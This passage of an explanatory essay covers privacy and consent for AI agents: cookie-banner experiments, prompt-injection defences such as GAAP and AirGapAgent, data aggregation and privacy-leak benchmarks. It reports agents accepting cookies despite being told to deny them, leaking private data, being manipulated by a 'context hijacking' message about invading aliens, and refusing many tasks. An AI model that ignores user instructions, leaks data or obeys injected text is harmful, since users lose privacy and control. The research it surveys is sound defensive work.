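Other tracking continued. The average number of tracking libraries, which are pieces of other companies' code inside an app, barely changed (3.7 before and 3.6 after). The average number of tracking addresses an app contacted when first opened rose from 4.0 to 4.7, though contacting one does not prove that a company tracked the individual. Many apps also sent details such as the phone's model and language, which companies can combine to recognise a device. Umeng, a subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba, gave nine apps a shared identifier that could have replaced Apple's.

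Apple's rules forbid this, but the calculation ran on Umeng's servers, where Apple could not block it. Kollnig and colleagues reported it in November 2021. In February 2022, some apps were still fetching the identifier, and others had encrypted the exchange. A small test on a newer version of Apple's software did not reproduce the behaviour, so it may have stopped. The button's wording, "Ask App Not to Track", was accurate, because the phone withheld Apple's advertising identifier but depended on the app to comply with the rest of the request.

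### Agents told to refuse cookies

People who let an agent browse for them also let it answer the cookie banners. In *Invisible Consent*, Saito, Kataiwa and colleagues (2026) ran 24,120 trials in which agents used a real browser to visit mock websites that each opened with a banner blocking the page. The researchers varied the model, the banner design, the kind of site and the instructions. Some agents received no extra instruction, some were told "You MUST deny all cookies for user privacy", and others had a task framed as an emergency.

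Without an extra instruction, agents accepted cookies in 84.5% of the 6,169 trials in which they gave the banner an explicit answer. With the instruction to deny all, they still accepted in 14.4% of 6,351 such trials. The models differed enormously:

| Model | Accepted with no instruction | Accepted when told to deny all |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98.0% | 46.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90.0% | 25.6% |
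| Claude Sonnet 4 | 88.1% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.2% | 2.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 73.9% | 8.0% |
| o4-mini | 70.3% | 3.2% |

If each model contributed about the same number of trials, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro account for roughly four-fifths of the acceptances that broke the instruction. The 14.4% is therefore a poor estimate of any particular agent's rate.

The banner's design mattered as well. The next table shows six of the nine designs.

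| Banner | Accepted with no instruction | Accepted when told to deny all |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No "decline" button | 100.0% | 46.7% |
| Boxes ticked in advance | 98.7% | 37.3% |
| Manipulative wording | 98.6% | 12.1% |
| Plain comparison banner | 92.0% | 5.2% |
| "Decline" highlighted | 61.8% | 1.0% |
| "Consequence" banner, which favours privacy | 24.6% | 2.8% |

Without an instruction about cookies, the website's design strongly influenced whether agents accepted them, much as it does with human visitors. An instruction to deny all cookies reduced this influence but did not remove it. When a banner had no "decline" button, agents with this instruction still accepted almost half the time, when they should have looked for another way to refuse or stopped and told the user.

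All six models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may follow the instruction more reliably. But greater capability did not guarantee this in the experiment, since Gemini 2.5 Pro disobeyed more than nine times as often as the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. Even at Claude Sonnet 4's failure rate of 1.8%, an agent answering 20 banners a day would accept at least one on about 30% of days, if its failures were independent (1 − 0.982²⁰).

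### Instructions and enforced rules

An instruction is only one part of the text that the model reads, so the banner's wording and the goal of finishing the task also affect whether it follows a user's "deny all cookies". An attacker can also use prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a page or email that the agent will read.

With deterministic enforcement, a program outside the model stores the user's answer. The model can only propose actions, and the program checks each one before it happens. For example, a browser that blocks a tracker's cookies will block them whichever button the agent clicks. The website may still record the click as consent, though, and track the person in some other way.

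Users often can't tell which kind of control a setting uses. Claude's "Needs approval" and Robb's minimum price both looked like fixed rules, but neither was binding.

Fixed code also has to recognise what it should block. A filter that searches outgoing messages for "14 Elm Street" would miss "the red house opposite the Elm Street school". A more reliable method is to track where each piece of information came from, even if the agent rewords it before sending it.

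### How GAAP checks a disclosure

GAAP is a research system that works this way. Stanley, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data*, illustrate it with a user who asks an agent to check in for a flight. The agent needs details such as a date of birth and an airline rewards number, and GAAP controls where they go:

1. **Storage.** GAAP keeps each private item under a name. The model sees the name "date of birth" but not the date itself. If the model needs an item that isn't there, GAAP asks the user to supply or confirm it.
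2. **Planning.** The model writes a plan, which is a list of tool calls and simple "if" conditions. A separate program runs the plan and fills in the private values.
3. **Tracing.** The program labels every private value and passes the label on to anything derived from it. If the plan sends a message only when the user is over 18, the message carries the "date of birth" label even if it contains no date, because its arrival reveals something about the user's age.
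4. **Interception.** Before a tool call leaves the system, the program works out who would receive data from it. It relies on a short description of each tool, which might say that an email reaches the address in the "to" field.
5. **Checking.** The program looks up each pair of item and recipient in a table of the user's earlier answers. A saved "allow" lets that item go to that recipient, and a saved "deny" blocks the call.
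6. **Asking.** If the table has no answer for a pair, GAAP pauses and asks the user, for instance whether to email the contents of a particular file to a particular person. It then saves the answer, unless the user allows the disclosure just once.
7. **Logging.** GAAP records what each recipient has received. Suppose the airline later returns a check-in confirmation and the user wants to email it to a friend. GAAP knows that the airline has the user's passport number, so it treats the confirmation as possibly containing that number and checks whether the friend may have it.

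GAAP also treats the company that runs the model as a recipient, so the model can't receive a private value without permission. As a result, even if an attacker fully controlled the model's output, the program would still block any disclosure the user had not allowed.

The guarantee does not cover anything users type directly into a request, so they should write "given my age" instead of stating their age. It also depends on accurate tool descriptions, which Stanley and colleagues hope an open-source community will write and check. GAAP does not prevent every harmful action. An attacker might still get an agent to delete a file, as long as this disclosed nothing without permission.

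### What the guarantee costs

Stanley and colleagues tested seven prompt-injection attacks on each of 20 tasks. All seven succeeded on at least one task against an unprotected agent. Five succeeded when a second model judged each tool call, and five when a model wrote a policy for the task in advance, as in an earlier system called Conseca. None succeeded against GAAP. The researchers built this test themselves to suit the threats GAAP addresses, but the result is what we would expect from its design.

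The researchers also tested how well agents still did their work, using two existing sets of tasks, AgentDojo and AgentDyn, and assuming that the user approved every disclosure. GAAP completed about as many AgentDojo tasks as the unprotected agent, but its success rate was 10% lower on AgentDyn, where unexpected events are more common. In one case, the plan prohibited the model from repeating a checkout attempt. The shop then required a one-time passcode and another attempt, so the agent never finished the purchase.

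The 157 tasks in the two sets cost $80.78 in model fees with GAAP and $28.25 without it, or about 51 cents per task instead of 18. The average task took 188 seconds with GAAP instead of 28, mainly because the model had to write long plans, including branches that never ran. Many people would accept a three-minute wait for a flight check-in, but the same wait would be awkward in a conversation with a buyer.

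GAAP asked users an average of 1.5 questions per task over 100 tasks. About half of these concerned sharing data with the model itself. Without saved answers, the average would have been 3.8. One early task would have required 57 questions, but reusing saved answers, including those given earlier in the same task, cut this to 7.

At this rate, a user with five tasks a day would get seven or eight questions, compared with 160 decisions in the example where the user consents to every item separately. However, 80 of the 100 test tasks were variations on the other 20, which made earlier answers unusually easy to reuse. Conseca averaged only 0.2 questions per task because a model, rather than the user, classified many disclosures as safe.

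GAAP enforces whatever answer it has, even a careless one. Its saved answers apply regardless of the purpose of a disclosure and stay in force until the user removes them.

*AC4A* acts at an earlier stage, by limiting what the agent can access. Each permission combines a resource, such as the calendar for July, with an action, such as reading, and the system blocks any attempt without a matching permission. It could therefore keep an agent from reading the private appointments next to the one it needs, whether the agent operates web pages or calls tools directly. GAAP would let the agent's plan use those appointments and check only where the information went.

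An *AC4A* permission to read information does not restrict who may later receive it. An agent that may read July's appointments and also send emails could pass those appointments on. *AC4A* also relies on each application to specify correctly which permission an action needs, and the information it lets an agent see can reveal information it restricts. For example, an agent that can see only this week's calendar may learn about next week from an appointment marked "weekly". *AC4A* and GAAP could complement each other, with *AC4A* limiting what an agent can read and GAAP limiting what it can disclose.

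### After the data has left

Withdrawing a permission affects only later disclosures. If a user tells GAAP to stop sharing their date of birth with a shop, GAAP will block the next attempt, but the shop keeps the copy it already has.

GAAP also cannot track data once a recipient passes it on. It can label what an airline returns through the agent's tools, but it cannot detect what the airline gives to a partner. Asking the user about the partner beforehand would help only if someone knew about the partner and the airline kept its word.

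When a user refuses consent on a website, the refusal may not reach third parties. Kancherla, Bielova and colleagues (2025) wrote that nobody had previously studied what happens on the web when people withdraw consent. According to Tang and colleagues, an audit by Kancherla's group found that 74% of websites did not tell third parties about a refusal.

A tracker can apply a person's consent more widely than they intended. Rasaii, Dao and colleagues (2025) describe how a tracker can reuse a cookie that someone accepted on one website when they visit another, before they have answered the second site's banner. People may have accepted the original cookie only because the first site offered no easy way to refuse.

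How much a leak matters depends partly on whether the person can replace the data. They can change a password or cancel a card, which makes the recipient's copy useless. The one-time card numbers that Muse uses have this protection built in. But nobody can change their date of birth or erase a diagnosis, and changing an address means moving house. For data like this, a user's refusal has to come before the first disclosure. Afterwards, the user can at least check a log like GAAP's to find out whom to ask for deletion.

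## Combined data and other people

Even when a user judges a request well and the agent follows the decision, the recipient may combine the disclosed information with other data, and the information may concern other people whom the agent never asked for consent.

### How harmless items add up

Suppose an agent shops for a user, Dana, at a large online retailer. To find a grocery delivery slot, it shares the busy times in her calendar, which include an appointment every four weeks at a medical centre. It also orders folic acid from the retailer's pharmacy through a guest checkout, so the retailer cannot tell that both records concern the same customer until the agent gives the same delivery address for both orders.

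Suppose 2% of the retailer's customers are pregnant, so the odds that a given customer is pregnant are 1 to 49. Suppose also that the appointments are 10 times as common among pregnant customers as among others, and the pharmacy order 15 times as common. If the two clues occur independently within each group, the appointments multiply the odds by 10 and the order multiplies them by 15.

| What the retailer can use | Odds of pregnancy | Chance of pregnancy |
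| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither record | 1 to 49 | 2% |
| The calendar | 10 to 49 | 17% |
| The pharmacy order | 15 to 49 | 23% |
| Both, linked by the address | 150 to 49 | 75% |

The address is not evidence of pregnancy, and Dana would probably approve sharing it without thinking about it, but it triples the retailer's best estimate by connecting the other two records. If the agent had sent the address first, the pharmacy order would have been the disclosure that let the retailer combine the records. A prompt could mention earlier disclosures if the agent recorded them, but it could not warn Dana about later ones.

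Privacy scholars call this the aggregation problem. A survey of agent privacy, *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), uses the term "composition" for a disclosure that emerges only from combining two or more responses, and describes it as the outcome that per-step controls address least. GAAP, for instance, checks each item for each recipient separately, so it would let all three of Dana's items through if she had allowed each one. A check on combinations could use GAAP's log of what each recipient has received. But asking the user about combinations one at a time would be impractical, since ten items sent to one recipient already make 45 pairs.

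Linking scattered records used to take so much effort that the difficulty protected many people in practice. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) reports that agents weaken this protection. It found that they could identify people by combining weak clues with outside information.

Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, tested how well agents prevent data from being combined this way. They divided data among several agents so that no agent could work out the sensitive fact alone. In one example, an attacking agent collects customer names, purchases and insurance claims from three agents. John has no diagnosed heart condition, but he bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test, so the attacker can infer that he is checking himself for one.

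The table compares three defences across 119 scenarios.

| What the answering agents did | Sensitive questions blocked | Success on harmless tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reasoned step by step about each question | 31–39% for two of the three models | 64–76% |
| Also guessed what the questioner was after | 89–97% | 53–62% |
| Shared their earlier questions and answers, and let any one agent veto | 86–90% | 66–70% |

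Patil and colleagues gave the attacker a correct plan, so a real attacker would probably succeed less often. Still, the defence with the best balance relied on agents knowing what the others had already answered. A person looking at one consent prompt does not have that history, and pooling it creates another place where all the pieces are stored together.

### What an ordinary reply gives away

A single message can also contain enough clues to infer a private fact. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) had five recent models answer routine messages about hotels, meals and travel for invented users. The models could see stored memories that pointed to one sensitive fact the task did not require, such as diabetes, a religion or money trouble. Another model then read each reply and made as many as three guesses about the sender's private characteristics. The study subtracted the rate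 of correct guesses without those memories from the rate with them.

These are the results when the models had an instruction not to overshare:

| Model | Reply named the fact | Recipient could infer it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.0% | 25.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.9% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2.9% | 27.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 14.7% | 37.4% |

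In one example, an agent books a hotel for someone with diabetes and asks for a low-sugar breakfast and a fridge for medical supplies. It never mentions diabetes, so a filter for that word would find nothing. Asking only whether the room has a fridge would have met the same need more discreetly.

The rates overstate how often one reply would expose someone, because a case counted as a leak if any of five replies exposed someone. The guessing model also had instructions to look for private facts, whereas a hotel clerk is usually busy with other work. A company that ran a similar model over all its messages would resemble the test conditions more closely.

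Huang and colleagues recommend that an agent explain the risk and get approval before sending such a reply. The approval request would have to state that the message suggests the user has diabetes, so the agent would first have to notice this. More reasoning did not reliably help. When told not to overshare, GPT-6.1 Sol leaked 29.4% of the facts at its lowest reasoning setting and 28.6% at its highest.

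Even a refusal can reveal information. Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026), in *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, simulated 300 users with characteristics from American census data, who each talked to an assistant over 80 sessions. In runs where users were told not to state these characteristics, the rate of declining to discuss health insurance coverage was 14 percentage points higher among those without insurance than among those with it. After a refusal, the model's guess shifted towards "not covered".

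Memory made the assistant's record more revealing as the sessions went on. The assistant brought up facts from earlier conversations, and users confirmed them or let them stand. When users could say anything, 18.5% of their later messages in a session stated a personal fact outright if the assistant had memory, compared with 12.1% if it did not. Their opening messages hardly differed, which suggests that the assistant's replies caused the gap. Simulated users may be more forthcoming than real ones, but in a pilot with eight people, the assistant could infer more new facts about each of them with memory on. Telling the assistant not to state or presuppose personal facts removed most of the extra leakage and only slightly reduced the quality of its answers.

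### The other people in an inbox

Much of the data an agent reads about its user is also about other people. *Who are you?* (2026) describes an AI imitation built from one person's message archive, which included conversations with 2,949 other people who had not explicitly consented.

A consumer product now raises the same issue. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in its *ChatGPT Business* (2026) release notes a plugin that can search a Mac user's Apple Messages conversations and send replies. Sataua (2026) reported in *ChatGPT can now search years of your texts* that the person installing the plugin must approve several Mac permissions, but the other people in the conversations do not have to approve anything. OpenAI told Sataua that ChatGPT reads messages only when a request calls for them and does not index the whole history. The messages it reads stay on the Mac unless the user stores the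 chat in the cloud.

These limits matter, but the user who installed the plugin controls all of them. The plugin makes years of conversations searchable, while a forwarded text or screenshot exposes only an exchange that somebody picked out. Correspondents also cannot adjust what they write if they do not know about the plugin. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *ChatGPT gets all up in your iMessages* points out that people don't always know whether someone they are talking to has given a chatbot access.

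An agent with access to an inbox may pass on its contents in bulk. In a case study in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a Social Security number, bank details and medical information were placed in an agent's email without being marked as secret. The case illustrates how someone other than the owner can obtain such details by asking for the emails rather than the details. These details belonged to the agent's fictional owner, but a correspondent's details would be just as exposed.

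An agent can protect bystanders only if it notices them. *IDP-Bench* (Hussain, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models on 97 scenarios involving shared data, such as group photos, calendars and contact lists. Asked whether the data belonged to several people, six models answered correctly more than 90% of the time. But the right answer was always "yes", so a model that said "yes" to everything would have scored 100%. Asking the models to name the other people affected was a better test, and seven of the eight scored below 74% on it. The models came from the older Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, so current agents may do better.

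### The consenting minority

People can lose privacy even if they appear in nobody's inbox. Barocas and Nissenbaum (2014), in *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections*, argue that a few people who share their data can expose everyone who resembles them. They call this the "tyranny of the minority". Their example is the American retailer Target, which wanted to know which customers were pregnant:

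1. A small number of customers signed up for Target's baby shower registry, which revealed that they were expecting.
2. Analysts compared these customers' purchases with other people's and found distinctive shopping habits.
3. They searched for the same habits among the remaining customers, who had told Target nothing about a pregnancy.

Target could still estimate from a customer's shopping whether she was pregnant, even if she stayed off its baby registry. As the people who consent become more representative of everyone else, refusing gives the others less protection. Asking more clearly would not help, because the customers who joined the registry might have understood the request and still wanted to join.

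The argument has limits. Target could predict pregnancy because pregnancy changes what people buy, but the keyboard buyer could not have worked out where Robb lived from any amount of data about strangers. Predictions can also be wrong, though that may not reassure someone who is wrongly treated as pregnant.

### Two people who consent and both lose

*Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar effect in an economic model. A platform offers to buy users' data so that it can predict something about them. In this example, the improvement in prediction from the data ranges from 0 (no improvement) to 1 (a perfect prediction). Each person's data is a noisy signal about that person, and *ρ* is the correlation between two people's characteristics.

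Take two people, Ana and Ben, with *ρ* = 0.9. Suppose a perfect prediction about either of them is worth $1 to the platform but would cost that person $2 in lost privacy. The model's formulas then give the following for Ana:

- Ben's data alone reveals *ρ*²/2 = 0.405 about her.
- Her own data adds only (1 − 0.405)² / (2 − 0.405) = 0.222.
- She will therefore sell for anything above 2 × 0.222 = $0.44. If Ben had not sold, her data would have revealed 0.5, and she would have wanted $1.
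- If both sell, she loses 2 × (0.405 + 0.222) = $1.25 worth of privacy.

Ben faces the same calculation. If the platform offers each of them $0.45, their overall gains and losses are:

| | Ben sells | Ben refuses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Ana sells** | Each loses $0.80 | Ana loses $0.55, Ben loses $0.81 |
| **Ana refuses** | Ana loses $0.81, Ben loses $0.55 | Neither loses anything |

If Ana expects Ben to sell, she does a cent better by selling too. Both can consent freely, with full information, and end up 80 cents worse off than if neither had sold. The low price would also be poor evidence that they care little about privacy, because it is low mostly due to what the other person's data has already revealed.

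Ana and Ben could avoid the loss if each expected the other to refuse. This example depends on Acemoglu and colleagues' assumption that the platform chooses among the possible outcomes. To make sure that Ana sold her data regardless of Ben's choice, the platform would have to pay her more than $1. Together with Ben's $0.44, that would exceed the $1.25 that both people's data is worth to the platform.

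An agreement would not help if Ben cared much less about privacy than Ana. If a perfect prediction about him cost him only $0.50, he would sell for just over $0.25 whatever she did. Ana would then lose $0.81 if she refused, which puts a dollar figure on the harm from Barocas and Nissenbaum's consenting minority.

A correlation of 0.9 is very high for two strangers. With the same valuations of privacy, the platform would find it worthwhile to buy data from both people only if the correlation were above about 0.77. In larger groups, much weaker correlations can be enough. Acemoglu and colleagues give an example with two groups of ten, one of which cares little about privacy. If the other group cares enough, fairly small correlations between the two groups make the data market do more harm than good overall.

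Other people's data does not always hurt a person, though. In one case in *The Economics of Social Data* (2020), people's tastes are unrelated and their data has only errors in common, so a seller can learn nothing about one person from the others' data alone. Sun (2026), in *The Privacy Externality of Disclosing Correlated Data*, finds that some people gain and others lose. In Sun's example, an insurer charges either 1 or 3, and chooses the higher price if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that the customer values generous cover. Data about similar people would raise the customer's price from 1 to 3 if it moved the insurer's estimate from 30% to 40%, and would lower the price from 3 to 1 if it moved the estimate from 40% to 30%.

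Sun concludes that customers should be able to veto a seller's use of another person's record to set the price they are offered. In the model, this works better than banning disclosure or leaving it unregulated, because customers block the uses that harm them and keep those that help. The veto is still a form of consent, but it is exercised by the customer affected, who would need to know that the seller was using the record.

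### When one agent passes data to another

Agents that deal with each other can spread data well beyond the recipient a user approved. New America's *AI Agents and Memory* describes how a customer's shopping agent might send a shop's agent a bundle of credentials, payment methods, loyalty memberships and budget limits. Each item might help with the purchase, but a shop that knows the customer's budget also knows how much it could charge. New America warns that one request could set off actions the user neither authorises nor sees, across dozens of services.

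Later agents in a chain may learn something private even if nobody sends it to them. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) analyses a chain in which each agent sees its own private data and the previous agent's output. Each output can depend on the private data behind it, so the final output may reveal something about every agent's data. For example, a budgeting agent that reads a bank balance might tell a travel-booking agent to book only the cheapest seats, which hints at the balance without stating it.

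Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, set out "grand challenges" from a workshop of 30 experts in Valencia in March 2026. In one example, an agent gives a user's address to a restaurant, the booking fails, and the agent tries another. The first restaurant still has the address, although the user got nothing in return. If a user withdraws consent halfway through a task, another agent may not find out and may carry on as if the consent still applied. Ordinary actions can also reveal private information. For example, someone could work out from a pet-care assistant's delivery schedule that a home is empty.

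### Asking everyone affected

Jenkins and colleagues consider group consent and negotiation protocols necessary when an agent acts for several people. They do not specify how such protocols would work or whose consent should govern effects on bystanders who never used the agent.

Group consent seems workable for a few people who know each other. Flatmates could agree that their agents may give the address to couriers but not to marketplace buyers. For larger groups, the voting rule becomes a problem. If six people each independently approve a request 90% of the time, a rule requiring unanimity would approve it only 53% of the time. A majority vote would approve more requests, but it would let five people disclose something about the sixth over the sixth's objection.

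Asking for consent can itself disclose information. If an agent asked a whole family whether it could mention one member's diagnosis, it would reveal the diagnosis to the family. It would need to ask that person alone first, so it would have to know whom the information concerned. The models in Hussain and colleagues' test often got that wrong.

Group consent also could not cover a whole inbox. If each of the 2,949 people in the message archive spent ten seconds on a single request, they would spend more than eight hours in total. Target's customers would be even harder to ask, because nobody knows whom a prediction will affect until somebody makes it.

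### What a refusal can still protect

One could object that consent was never meant to solve these problems. A patient's consent to an operation does not settle whether the hospital is safe, but surgeons should still ask for it. Barocas and Nissenbaum largely agree, writing that consent still has a role in protecting privacy but should never have carried the entire burden.

A single refusal can still matter, as Dana's case shows. If she had collected the folic acid from a shop and refused to give the pharmacy her address, the retailer could not have used the address to link the two records, and its best estimate would have stayed at 23% instead of rising to 75%. A refusal works when the recipient cannot get the information elsewhere. This is often true of an address or a private message, but much less often of something the recipient can predict from shopping habits.

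Barocas and Nissenbaum compare consent to data use with consent in medical research, where a review board judges whether a study's likely benefits justify its risks before any patient sees a consent form. The patient's signature is therefore not the only safeguard. When an agent asks its user to approve a disclosure, there may have been no such review, and other people the disclosure affects may not know about the request.

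## Letting the agent judge what is appropriate to share

An agent could do part of such a review itself. It would apply the norms most people share about who may learn what, share information that fits them, withhold the rest, and ask the user only in doubtful cases. Unlike a system that predicts a user's answers from past choices, this agent needs no record of those choices and does not copy the user's mistaken clicks. But it has to identify and apply the norms correctly.

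### Turning the theory into a procedure

Contextual integrity suits this purpose because it specifies which facts to look at. Before each message or tool call, the agent would:

1. describe the planned disclosure by the theory's five parameters, such as its recipient and type of information;
2. compare that description with the norms of the setting the information came from;
3. share the item if it fits, withhold it if it clearly does not, and ask if a fact is missing or the norm is unclear.

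An agent can know all five parameters of a disclosure and still be unable to tell whether it is appropriate. *Privacy Reasoning in Ambiguous Contexts* (Yi, Suciu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone in insurance who tells an AI agent to send her client's insurance information to a coworker in a Slack direct message. The message is fine if the coworker is handling the client while she is on leave, but wrong if the coworker is a friend who wants to gossip. Gemini 2.5 Pro approved it on the grounds that such messages between coworkers are generally secure, but the test's label was "inappropriate".

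### AirGapAgent

An agent that judges for itself can also be tricked into sharing what it shouldn't. *AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that is booking a restaurant table when the other party claims that aliens have invaded and will attack unless the agent reveals the user's age. The paper calls this context hijacking. The attacker invents a situation in which sharing would be appropriate, so even an agent with good norms might comply.

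Their early design makes the main decision before the agent contacts anyone:

1. One model, the minimiser, reads the user's task and data and selects the items the task needs. It never sees anything the outside party writes.
2. A second model talks to the outside party and has access only to the selected items.
3. If the outside party asks for anything else, the system can pass the request to the user. A doctor might reasonably ask about lifestyle, for instance, even though the user only said to book an appointment.

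With Google's Gemini Ultra, an ordinary agent protected 94% of private data, but a single hijacking message cut that to 45%. AirGapAgent protected 97%.

The test used 20 invented users with 26 pieces of data each, and a language model decided which pieces suited which task. The model's labels for a doctor's appointment and a request for film ideas agreed on only 8 of the 26, so a single list of "sensitive" data would have served both tasks badly. Real inboxes are much messier than 26 labelled fields, though, and each test conversation had just one question and one answer.

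AirGapAgent also does little to protect data the task needs. A sale with home pickup requires the seller's address, so the minimiser would select it, and any buyer who asked could probably get it.

### Camber

Yi and colleagues studied missing facts, such as why the coworker wants the client's details. They took scenarios from two older benchmarks, PrivacyLens and ConfAIde, added versions where sharing was appropriate, and asked three models whether it was okay to share.

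On the 986 PrivacyLens scenarios, 86% to 92% of the disclosures that the models approved were appropriate. But they approved only 63% to 76% of all appropriate disclosures, so they more often erred by withholding. Their answers also depended on the wording of the question. When the researchers added a sentence about considering privacy norms, the share of appropriate disclosures that Claude 3.7 Sonnet approved fell from 63% to 44%.

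Yi and colleagues used the models' stated reasons to identify nine kinds of assumption that models make when a fact is missing, such as whether the channel is suitable, whether the recipient is authorised and whether the person concerned has consented. Their framework, Camber, adds a plausible fact of each kind. In one scenario, a new acquaintance asks an alumni relations coordinator for a graduate's year of graduation, and Camber adds that the coordinator is not allowed to share alumni data externally. Adding such facts raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on a measure that combines both kinds of error from 77 to an average of 91 out of 100, while adding arbitrary detail left it at 77.

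The gain is close to a best case, because a model wrote the added facts to support the correct answer. A real user's reply could be vague, mistaken or irrelevant. Even so, the most useful fact in the PrivacyLens scenarios was whether the person concerned had consented. An agent that applies norms therefore still often depends on consent, although it may be able to look it up instead of asking again.

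### How often agents leak

Early benchmarks tested chatbots. *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* (2023) introduced ConfAIde, a benchmark with four levels. At the lowest level, the model judges how sensitive people would consider a type of information, and the higher levels add social situations. In one kind of test, a model writing up a meeting can fail by reminding Alice to attend her own surprise party. Mireshghallah, one of the benchmark's creators, recalls in *What Does It Mean for Agentic AI to Preserve Privacy?* (2025) that GPT-3.5 revealed secrets 95% of the time and GPT-4 22%. In half of these disclosures, the model acknowledged that the information was private and revealed it anyway.

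PrivacyLens (2024) found a similar gap between the norms models could state and their behavior when carrying out instructions. AgentDAM (2025) tested whether web agents used or disclosed private information unnecessary for their task.

Four benchmarks from 2026 are more demanding. *CI-Work* covers office tasks, and *Capable but Careless* covers agents that work across six personal apps. In *AgentCIScope*, Guo, Chen and colleagues tested 12 combinations of model and agent software on tasks involving programs such as Gmail, Slack and PayPal. In *PrivacyFlow*, Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues present PrivacyBench, in which a user gives an agent about six tasks in a row while new emails and appointments arrive. The table shows how often the agents leaked without special protection.

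| Benchmark | Size | Lowest leak rate | Highest leak rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *CI-Work* | 125 scenarios | 15.8% (DeepSeek-R1) | 50.9% (Grok-3) |
| *Capable but Careless* | 117 scenarios | 13.7% (Claude Opus 4.7) | 98.3% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| AgentCIScope | 936 tasks | 32.5% (Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code) | 94.4% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
| PrivacyBench | 5,873 tasks | 10.5% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) | 31.9% (Kimi K2) |

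Gemini 3.8 Flash has the worst result on AgentCIScope and the best on PrivacyBench. Much of the difference comes from how the researchers chose the tasks. AgentCIScope kept only tasks on which an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol had leaked information, and its instructions encourage oversharing, for example by asking for a self-contained briefing. *Capable but Careless* also searched for scenarios that made agents leak. PrivacyBench contains traps too, but Staab and colleagues did not discard the tasks that agents handled well.

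Selection is only one reason the rankings differ. The software around the model also matters, since Claude Opus 5 leaked in 32.5% of AgentCIScope tasks in Claude Code and 43.6% in OpenClaw. In PrivacyBench, Gemini models wrote the scenarios and judged the results, which could have favoured other Gemini models. So I would not use any of these figures to estimate how often a consumer's agent leaks.

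In PrivacyBench, 86% to 92% of leaks happened on tasks that the agent completed successfully, so a user who checks only whether the job is done will miss most of them. The chance of a leak also grows over a sequence of tasks. Gemini 3.8 Flash leaked on 10.5% of tasks, but 47.1% of the sequences contained at least one leak.

In AgentCIScope, agents leaked personal preferences 84.7% of the time and booking details 76.5%, compared with 29.4% for social security numbers and 17.1% for credit card details. People in the permission studies were also most careful with data they recognised as sensitive. An agent that decides what to share in a person's place may therefore overlook many of the same risks.

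Most lapses seem to depend on the task rather than on chance. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code leaked in 32.5% of tasks on the first run and in 46.0% at least once over five runs. If the runs had been independent, the second figure would have been about 86% (1 − 0.675⁵). This is fairly good news for developers, because testing can find mistakes that an agent repeats.

An agent can also have a low leak rate because it refuses many tasks. In *Capable but Careless*, GPT-5.4 refused 41.9% of scenarios. It leaked in 18.8% of all scenarios, but in 32.4% of those it attempted.

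### What makes agents more careful

Giving an agent a general instruction to protect privacy achieves little. In PrivacyBench, this changed the share of tasks without a leak by at most 3.2 percentage points, and Gemini 3.8 Flash did slightly worse with the instruction.

In *Capable but Careless*, more specific instructions helped much more. When agents had to name the recipient and the norms for that recipient before writing, the leak rate on attempted tasks fell from 51.7% to 16.2%, averaged over three models. The share of outputs with all the necessary information rose from 63% to 86%. But an instruction to read only the fields the task required reduced the leak rate almost as much, to 19.0%, so the benefit may come from precise instructions in general as much as from contextual integrity.

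Training can help too. *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* reports that training on about 700 synthetic examples substantially reduced inappropriate disclosure without harming task performance.

Staab and colleagues' system, PrivacyFlow, comes closest to the full procedure. Before the agent acts, a planning stage records where each item came from, why it was collected, who it is about and what the recipient already knows. It then works out what the recipient could infer from the combination, checks the plan against norms, and decides whether to proceed, block the action or consult the user. Before consulting the user, it tries omitting the item, making it less precise or masking part of it.

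Across six models, PrivacyFlow cut the number of tasks with a leak by between 53% and 80%. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, the share of sequences without any leak rose from 52.9% to 75.1%, though each sequence took almost four times as long. Usefulness fell more with some other models; DeepSeek V3.2's average task completion score dropped from 0.90 to 0.72.

In half of the 200 remaining failures that Staab and colleagues classified, the agent sent more than the task required, such as a full street address when the recipient only needed to confirm a postcode. PrivacyFlow also lacks deterministic enforcement, because the model that carries out the plan receives a list of approved items only as guidance and can depart from it.

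### Mistakes and disagreements

These benchmarks count a leak whenever an agent sends something that a label forbids. The agent may have misapplied a norm that its user accepts, a mistake that better reasoning can fix. But the user may instead disagree with the label, and only the user can settle that.

AgentCIScope is designed to exclude cases on which people would disagree. A language model judged each disclosure while playing three characters, one strict about privacy, one pragmatic and one fairly unconcerned. Guo and colleagues kept an item only if all three considered the disclosure inappropriate, and they also checked it against the text of a privacy law. An agent that leaks one of these items has therefore probably made a mistake. However, the model was only imitating people, and the method removes the disputed cases, in which asking the user would be most useful.

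Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *PrivacyAlign*, instead showed 599 human annotators pairs of agent-written messages and asked whether each message leaked sensitive information. Two annotators gave the same answer about a message 78.4% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.558, usually described as moderate.

This limits how well any shared norm can serve individuals. The best an agent could do without knowing the user is to side with the majority every time, and the 78.4% allows two extreme cases:

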